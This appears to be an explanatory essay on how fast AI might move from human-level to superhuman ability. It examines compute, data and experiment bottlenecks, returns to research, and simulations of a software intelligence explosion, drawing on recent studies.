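# What could slow the move from human-level to superhuman AI: limits of compute, data, verification and deployment

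## Background: from human-level to superhuman AI, and how one slow step limits the whole

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large organisations of people across a very broad range of them. Nobody knows how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take, and published views range from months to decades. The argument for a quick step is that building AI is itself cognitive work, so AI that can do such work can help to build its successor, which can then do the work better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called its result an "intelligence explosion". The argument for a slow step is that AI development also needs chips, electricity, data, experiments that take time, and ways of telling whether a change has helped.

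AI has begun to help build AI, with people still involved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They also cite figures from Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development work that AI carried out by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Full recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic states that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

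### AGI, superintelligence and the routes between them

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study of the path from human-level to superhuman AI, which it has since revised. The study places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outdo people at many things, so the first AGI will already be superhuman in much of what it does. The remaining work toward AGI is on the tasks where AI is still worse than an ordinary person.

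Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet a much higher standard, outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system at expert level in everything, but no better, would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

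An ASI could consist of millions of copies of one system working in parallel, rather than a single mind. This is a large part of why Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. Engineers can copy a program with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and pass one copy's experience to all the others, none of which is possible with people.

They describe four routes from AGI to ASI:

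- Scaling continues what has driven the past decade: larger models, more data and more computing power.
- A paradigm shift would bring in learning methods or architectures that depart sharply from today's large pretrained networks.
- Group agency would make a collective of AGI systems far more capable than any of its members, as a research institute is more capable than one scientist.
- Recursive improvement would have AI speed up the research that produces better AI.

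These routes can be pursued at the same time, and progress on one may help the others. Only scaling has a history long enough to fit a curve to, so forecasts about the other three rely heavily on models and analogy.

### Effective compute

Compute is computing power, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations or in chips and the time they run. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a company's effective compute triples without any new chips.

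Genewein and colleagues build their growth estimate from three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Algorithms need about a third as much compute each year for the same performance, which counts as a factor of 3. Since the three compound,

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

and they round this down to 10, an order of magnitude a year. Three years at that pace give a factor of a thousand, and ten years a factor of ten billion.

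Other estimates are higher, mostly because they include more sources of progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies three annual growth factors: 4.5 for the compute behind notable training runs, the same factor of 3 for algorithms, and another 3 for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. The result is growth of more than 30 times a year. The last factor comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, so it deserves less weight than the other two.

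Effective compute measures an input to AI systems, and their ability may not grow at the same rate. If each step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute yields only linear growth in ability. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues regard both as possible, along with anything in between.

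Splitting the growth into factors also makes the effect of a given shortage easier to see. If spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four a year, on the same authors' conservative estimate. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

### Three feedback loops

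AI could improve each of these factors. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better synthetic data (training data that AI systems or simulations produce) and better ways to use compute while a model is running. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

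The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't require building anything. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time a loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. A loop with a generation time of three months completes twelve cycles in the time a three-year loop completes one, so even modest gains per cycle can add up to more. When AI progress accelerates through the software loop with little or no new hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Software research still needs chips, however, so a loop that adds none is limited to those already installed.

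All three loops must eventually level off. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how much each could still increase effective compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They estimate that software could add about 13. Chip technology could add about 2 with the current way of making chips, or about 6 if chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Chip production could add about 5 with energy captured on Earth, and another 9 if solar power in space could collect the sun's whole output.

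The software figure is the least certain of these. A human lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10²⁴ operations, while a hypothetical future model would be trained with 10²⁹, which leaves five orders of magnitude of room for improvement. The estimate adds between four and twelve more on the argument that the brain is itself far from an ideal learner. The total ranges from 9 to 17, with 13 as the midpoint. This is presented as a rough research note, but even nine orders of magnitude would take about nineteen years to use up if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. If software progress stops soon after AGI, physical limits are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

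### Exponential, faster than exponential, S-shaped

Feedback does not by itself mean explosion. Write *A* for the level of AI capability and d*A*/d*t* for the speed at which it rises. In exponential growth that speed is proportional to the level already reached:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

The constant *k* sets the growth rate, and each doubling takes the same time as the last. AI progress, measured by effective compute, has roughly followed this pattern for a decade.

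Growth becomes faster than exponential when doubling *A* more than doubles the speed. The usual way to model this is to raise *A* to a power *m* greater than 1:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵐ

With *m* = 2, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 2, so the curve passes every finite level within two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the date when the curve goes vertical a singularity. Whether AI research can meet the condition depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

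Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, where *A* becomes infinite in finite time. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, *A* eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at all times. Economics-style models miss this case because they assume that d*A*/d*t* is proportional to a power of *A*, and any such model that grows faster than exponentially ends in a singularity. Ord also finds that a singularity requires the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least some fixed time, however short, growth can become extremely steep but cannot reach a singularity, no matter how much each round gains.

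Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Real growth meets a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S. The simplest equation for this puts a brake on exponential growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *K* is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be without one, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower. The early part of the curve is therefore almost impossible to tell from a pure exponential, so a smooth record of past progress is very weak evidence of how near the ceiling is. A ceiling also doesn't rule out an explosion, because even a short period of hyperbolic growth could raise capability by many orders of magnitude before growth slows.

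### Amdahl's law

A different kind of restraint comes from the way a job divides into parts. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out why adding processors to a computer brings less than one might hope: some of the work cannot use them. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that goes to tasks which now run faster, and *s* the factor by which they run faster. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as ever. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and so

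speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster, and people do the other 10% at their old pace. The research then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about 9 times faster. The human part accounts for 92% of the new total time. Even if AI's part took no time at all, the overall speed-up would only reach 10. If AI instead does 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the research takes 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199 of the original time, and the speed-up is about 50.

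People draw opposite lessons from this arithmetic. Sceptics emphasise that a hundredfold speed-up on 90% of the work yields only a ninefold speed-up overall, but that would still fit ten years of research into thirteen months. Speeding up 99% of the work would fit them into about ten weeks. That is more than five times faster with no improvement in *s*, so the disagreement is mainly about what the last few per cent of the work consists of and whether AI will learn to do it.

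*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree on this point. The report, based on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes four ways automated AI research could unfold. In the first, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, the remaining obstacles are overcome one by one, and progress explodes. In the second, automation spreads, but its gains are too small to drive the next round, and capability levels off early. The third follows Amdahl's law. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise the research programmes and operate the data centres, and those tasks limit the overall pace. In the fourth, which the report calls the expanding pie, people keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

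New evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can interpret it to fit its own view. When models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a fault in the software tools around the models.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed, so its estimates of how much research can speed up tend to be too low. A computer has to execute every step of its program, but a laboratory can change its methods when one input becomes much more abundant. With almost unlimited analysis, for example, it might learn more from each experiment and run fewer of them. How far such substitution can go is an empirical question, and for AI research it is among the most disputed.

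### What a limit can do

In the strict sense, a bottleneck is an input or step that caps the speed of the whole process, however much the other inputs grow. A friction slows progress without capping it. Much of the disagreement about AI progress comes from using the word "bottleneck" for different effects.

A limit can stop progress, so that capability levels off and adding more of the other inputs does not help. The level at which this happens matters as much as whether it happens, since a plateau just above AGI would lead to a very different world than a plateau ten orders of magnitude higher would.

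Some limits slow progress once, without slowing it further over time. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the factors above would leave effective compute rising 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3) instead of about 11 times. A thousandfold increase would then take about four and a half years instead of not quite three, but growth would still be exponential. The slow tenth in the Amdahl example also has a one-time effect, reducing a hundredfold acceleration to a ninefold one. Other limits slow progress more with each advance, and may eventually stop it.

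A limit can also change which abilities advance first. Forethought expects the fastest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower gains where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development and high-energy physics. Mathematics already fits this pattern. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The definition of ASI requires superiority in virtually every domain, so when AI meets it depends on the slowest domain. AI could transform several fields, or become dangerous in them, years before then.

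Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, each with forces that might counter it. They leave open which would stall progress for years and which would only slow it.

| Candidate bottleneck | What could counter it |
|---|---|
| Data wall: too little new, high-quality training data | Synthetic data, simulations, learning by trial and error; methods that need less data |
| Resources: the need for money, chips and energy outgrows supply | Revenue from AI, gains in efficiency, large-scale construction |
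| Limits of the paradigm: large pretrained neural networks are not enough | Extensions of current methods or new ones, with AI helping in the search |
| Research gets harder: each advance takes more effort | More capable AI researchers that need fewer experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier: systems trained on human concepts may fail to form new ones | Large collectives of fast AI systems; learning through interaction with the world |
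| Evaluation problem: no fast, general way to score ability above the human level | AI that builds evaluations and helps human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown: accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to restrictions | Economic and political pressure; competition between countries |

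## Whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

For half a century the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort kept rising while each researcher achieved less in crop yields, medicine and the records of individual firms.

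AI research may well follow this pattern, with each gain in algorithms taking more work than the last. Unusually, though, its product can do the research. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as similar examples from human research, since they let more people work in parallel and avoid repeating what others had done.

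### The law of motion

Economists model this race with an equation that goes back to Jones's work on growth in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of compute can do, and *F* is the research effort at any moment. The constant θ is the progress that one unit of effort produces when *A* is 1.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is 1, a research team of constant size raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage. Any value below 1 means ideas get harder to find in Bloom's sense. The exponent λ describes crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers, because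 they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

As long as people do the research, *F* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that needs half the compute then doubles the number of researchers those chips can run, so *F* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *F*, and folding the fixed compute into θ, gives

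d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(φ + λ)

This is the power-law equation for faster-than-exponential growth, with φ + λ as the exponent. Growth accelerates if φ + λ exceeds 1. When φ is below 1, that is the same condition as

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The ratio r measures the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

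Moore's law shows that ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and his co-authors studied, transistor counts doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled little more than four times, so r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was about 5 for chips. People did the research and their numbers grew slowly, so progress didn't run away.

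A small difference in r has large effects once AI supplies the effort. With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, that factor is about 0.89. When the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, then take 6.3 months. If r is 0.7, the factor is about 1.35 and the same ten doublings take 53 months, or nearly four and a half years.

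Even in the slower case, software would improve quickly at first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the recent yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

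As Ord observes, the equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since more efficient algorithms only allow more copies of the same researcher to run. AI that could also make itself more intelligent might do better than the equation predicts.

### Estimating r from past research

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the history of human work, before AI takes over any of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for several kinds of algorithm, using the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort. Eth and Davidson collect the results:

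| Kind of algorithm | Epoch AI's central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving large logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

They also give a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Few of those programmers were looking for better algorithms, so the estimate deserves little weight.

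Eth and Davidson adjust these numbers upwards to cover AI software as a whole, for two reasons, each of which might as much as double them. Better training methods combine with other gains, such as ways to make a finished model run faster. Software research also produces new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss. The adjusted range is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which grew throughout the period behind the estimates but would stay fixed in their scenario.

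The range is wide, and the evidence for it is thin. Headcount doesn't measure how good the researchers were. The image recognition figure, the most relevant in the table, concerns the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson report preliminary work at Epoch AI that puts r for language models at least as high, but the adjustments still rest on judgement.

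Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead count experimental compute as part of research effort. They assume that efficiency, staff and chips have each tripled every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. This result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. They also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress across all the methods that go into a model, which would raise the return to 2.1 (log 10 / log 3).

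*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would put φ below 1, as most models of an intelligence explosion already assume. How far below 1 is still uncertain, and the estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold.

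### Simulating the explosion

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what might follow full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. The company's compute then stays fixed, and the simulation draws four quantities at random from these ranges:

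| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the simulation, the explosion has about a 60% chance of producing at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing ten or more. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from compute and software combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress require six years' worth of software gains.

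The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and more on that than on feedback. In the median case, software improves eight times as fast from the first day, so one year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. Nobody has measured this initial speed-up. Five researchers gave estimates between 2 and 20 for overall progress, and a simple economic model suggested 15 for software. Forethought chose 8 to be cautious. Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder, because it requires about ten orders of magnitude of improvement, which is possible only if the limits of software are at least that far away.

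The median r of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. The first doubles it to 2.8, because a gain in training efficiency also makes a more capable model possible. Improvements made after training raise it to about 4. Fixed compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and the loss of the easy discoveries that came with each new scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. The last adjustment, to 1.2, allows for returns getting worse before AI takes over the research. Most of these steps multiply, so an error in one carries through to the final figure. The evidence for the doubling is small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down from the start.

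Crossing the threshold also matters less in this simulation than in the example with λ = 1. At the median, λ is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%, partly because of crowding and partly because experiments need compute as well as thought. If r stayed constant, ten doublings would take 8.6 times as long as the first at r = 1.2 and about 15 times as long at r = 0.7. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the corresponding figures with λ = 1 were 6.3 and 53.

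The explosion ends because r falls steadily. Each time software doubles, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, or a little under two of the eleven orders of magnitude. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly. Forethought acknowledges that returns might worsen much earlier, or hold up until the limit is close.

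Acceleration could also stop if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half the total and AI cuts one to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stalls until the other improves. They call this a growth spurt. A single component may also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can speed up by at most a factor of two.

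Other feedback loops could sustain growth even if software alone would not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors and the extra output that pays for more research. In a simple simulation from the paper, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an explosion, though the explosion would then depend on slower industries.

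### How far software can improve

A limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away leaves a great deal of room. Davidson and colleagues had put the distance at 9 to 17 by comparing a hypothetical future model with a human lifetime of learning. The newer estimate makes the same comparison with a smaller model, trained with 10²⁸ operations. Allowing for uncertainty, this gives two to six orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. The rest comes from ways in which Forethought thinks a machine could learn better than people do:

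| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
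| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these factors add 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap.

The first row has the largest figure and one of the least certain. It takes a rule from language models, which calls for about twenty words or word fragments of training text per adjustable number in the network, and applies it to the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, though a brain may follow a very different rule. The first three rows also assume that somebody can supply much more or much better data.

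There is no precedent for a gain of this size. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. That is almost three orders of magnitude in seven years, while even the low estimate of the remaining room for improvement is six. Larger gains may still be possible, since AI could do far more research than people have. But the estimate describes what might be possible in principle, without evidence that researchers could achieve it at a bearable cost.

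The distance to the limit affects when acceleration ends as well as where progress stops. In the simulation, if r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one order of magnitude of progress when the limit is six orders of magnitude away, and after about 2.7 when the limit is sixteen away.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that, on current data, AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress, but thinks each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money. He also doubts that AI is close to doing research alone. In OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, its models reached an 80% success rate without help only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes.

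How steeply returns appear to diminish depends on the scales used for compute and capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure that combines many benchmarks, rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so its curve flattens when compute is plotted on a linear scale. But a point on the index isn't necessarily a natural unit of capability. If capability is instead defined as the exponential of the index, 1% more compute brings about 6.5% more capability, and the same data show steeply increasing returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale cancels out when the effects are multiplied around the whole feedback loop, from capability to research effort and back to capability. A flattening curve for one link therefore can't show that the loop is weak.

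They calculate that, with a return to research of 1, the whole loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, so the loop would need to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If they are right, Naam's number becomes plausible. In the same formula, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a total productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times. Technical workers in another survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and research as a whole gains less because it also depends on compute. Naam's range is a defensible description of AI research in 2026, though the calculation is rough. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation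 that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call their calibration a first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The number is a much weaker guide to what happens after full automation. While people still do part of the work, Amdahl's law limits what better AI can add. As AI takes over more tasks, each further gain in its ability should affect a larger share of research. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is probably getting stronger, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Naam replies, correctly, that diminishing returns persist even when AI does everything, but r can still exceed 1, as it did for chips.

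Naam's later *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* bears more directly on r. He finds that adding agents helps solve many problems faster, but that the benefit often fades very quickly on harder ones. Estimates of r come from communities of people with different training and ideas. If copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ will be lower for AI, and r will fall in proportion. For example, a λ one third lower would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.8.

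But a company can use its efficiency gains to run each copy faster or build a more capable model, not just to run more copies. At Forethought's median values, having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8, while having researchers who think thirty times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Naam admits that experimental data on large groups of agents are sparse, and many people credit a large group with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

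### Lossy self-improvement

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI, but expects much of the gain to be lost at each step. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, for three reasons. First, AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a fixed test, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together across many goals. Lambert recalls that an earlier wave of enthusiasm for automatic machine learning, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, never changed how he worked. Second, adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Third, he expects research leaders to keep deciding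 who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

The prediction of linear progress has the same problem of scale as Naam's curves. A straight line on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in effective compute, so both sides could cite the same chart as support. A person can direct only a limited number of agents today, but that limit disappears if AI can choose the tasks as well as a person can. Human control over budgets may last longer, though Lambert doesn't consider it a substantial friction.

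His point about narrow targets is harder to dismiss, because an AI that excels at one measurable goal may still be poor at building a better general model. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems within three years. He thinks both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and both let AI practise on problems with answers it can check. The comparison works best for tasks such as making code run faster, where a test gives a quick and clear result. It is weaker for changes to a model's basic design, which can look good in a small trial but fail in a large one.

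## Computing power for experiments

Theory seldom settles whether a design change will improve a model or which of two training methods will work better, so researchers run many trials, mostly on models far smaller than the one they hope to build. Companies also use compute to generate synthetic data and to train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Epoch AI estimated, from reported expenses and the likely cost of each released model, that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It puts the total cost of OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion that year and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

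The condition r > 1 came from an equation in which AI labour was the only input that grew. If the number of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips grows, the number of chips available for experiments does not grow with it. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

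*F* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *F* is research effort, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is the thinking that people and AI contribute. Both inputs equal 1 today, and α is the weight of compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher.

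If ρ is above 0, so that σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. At ρ = 0 the formula turns into *F* = *K*^α · *L*^(1 − α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. More thinking then always helps, though with equal weights it takes four times as much to double the pace. Below 0 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one caps the result. To find the cap, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without end. Because ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

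*F* = α^(1/ρ)

or 2^(−1/ρ) when the two weights are equal.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies this formula, with equal weights, to AI research. The table shows the ceilings and the speed-up from 900 times as much thinking, the level at which Forethought's simulation of full automation starts.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
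|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | 1 | 30 times | no ceiling |

At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make algorithms improve only six times as fast as they do now. This ceiling depends heavily on ρ. Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling 32-fold, but with 900 times as much thinking, the speed-up rises only from 10-fold to 17-fold. Even a careful measurement of the first effects of automation would therefore reveal little about how high the ceiling is.

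Equal weights are a convenient but generous assumption. In a company that minimises costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute therefore has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling drops from 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

The ceiling limits the pace of research. If the company reached it, progress would continue, but the pace would depend on how fast the company acquires more chips or reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

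### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used 0.7, from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. That value corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a sixfold ceiling.

Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but one way to derive it is from the law of motion. If φ is 0, the percentage gain from constant effort halves every time efficiency doubles. With research at six times today's pace, percentage growth would then fall back to today's rate after efficiency improved sixfold.

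Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He gives these numbers little weight for several reasons. One is that the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying studies often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but the true one could be higher or lower.

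Long-run studies also find values of ρ closer to 0. In 2003 the economist Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms that suddenly have more workers cannot use them well without more machines, but over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would need to test new ways of doing research, and the tests would use compute. Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which AI systems replace experimental compute entirely by working through an experiment's calculations in their own reasoning. That reasoning would also run on chips, and would need far more of them than the experiment itself, so the case shows only that the ceiling could be exceeded in principle.

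Factory studies count workers but do not measure what happens when every worker becomes smarter or thinks faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the factory studies do leave out this effect, which biases the estimates towards overstating the bottleneck.

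Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking, he doubts that the maximum is below 10 and is sceptical that it is below 30. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. A maximum above 30 requires ρ to be above −0.2 with equal weights, or above −0.12 if compute has two thirds of the weight. The argument rests on intuition about a situation that nobody has observed, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

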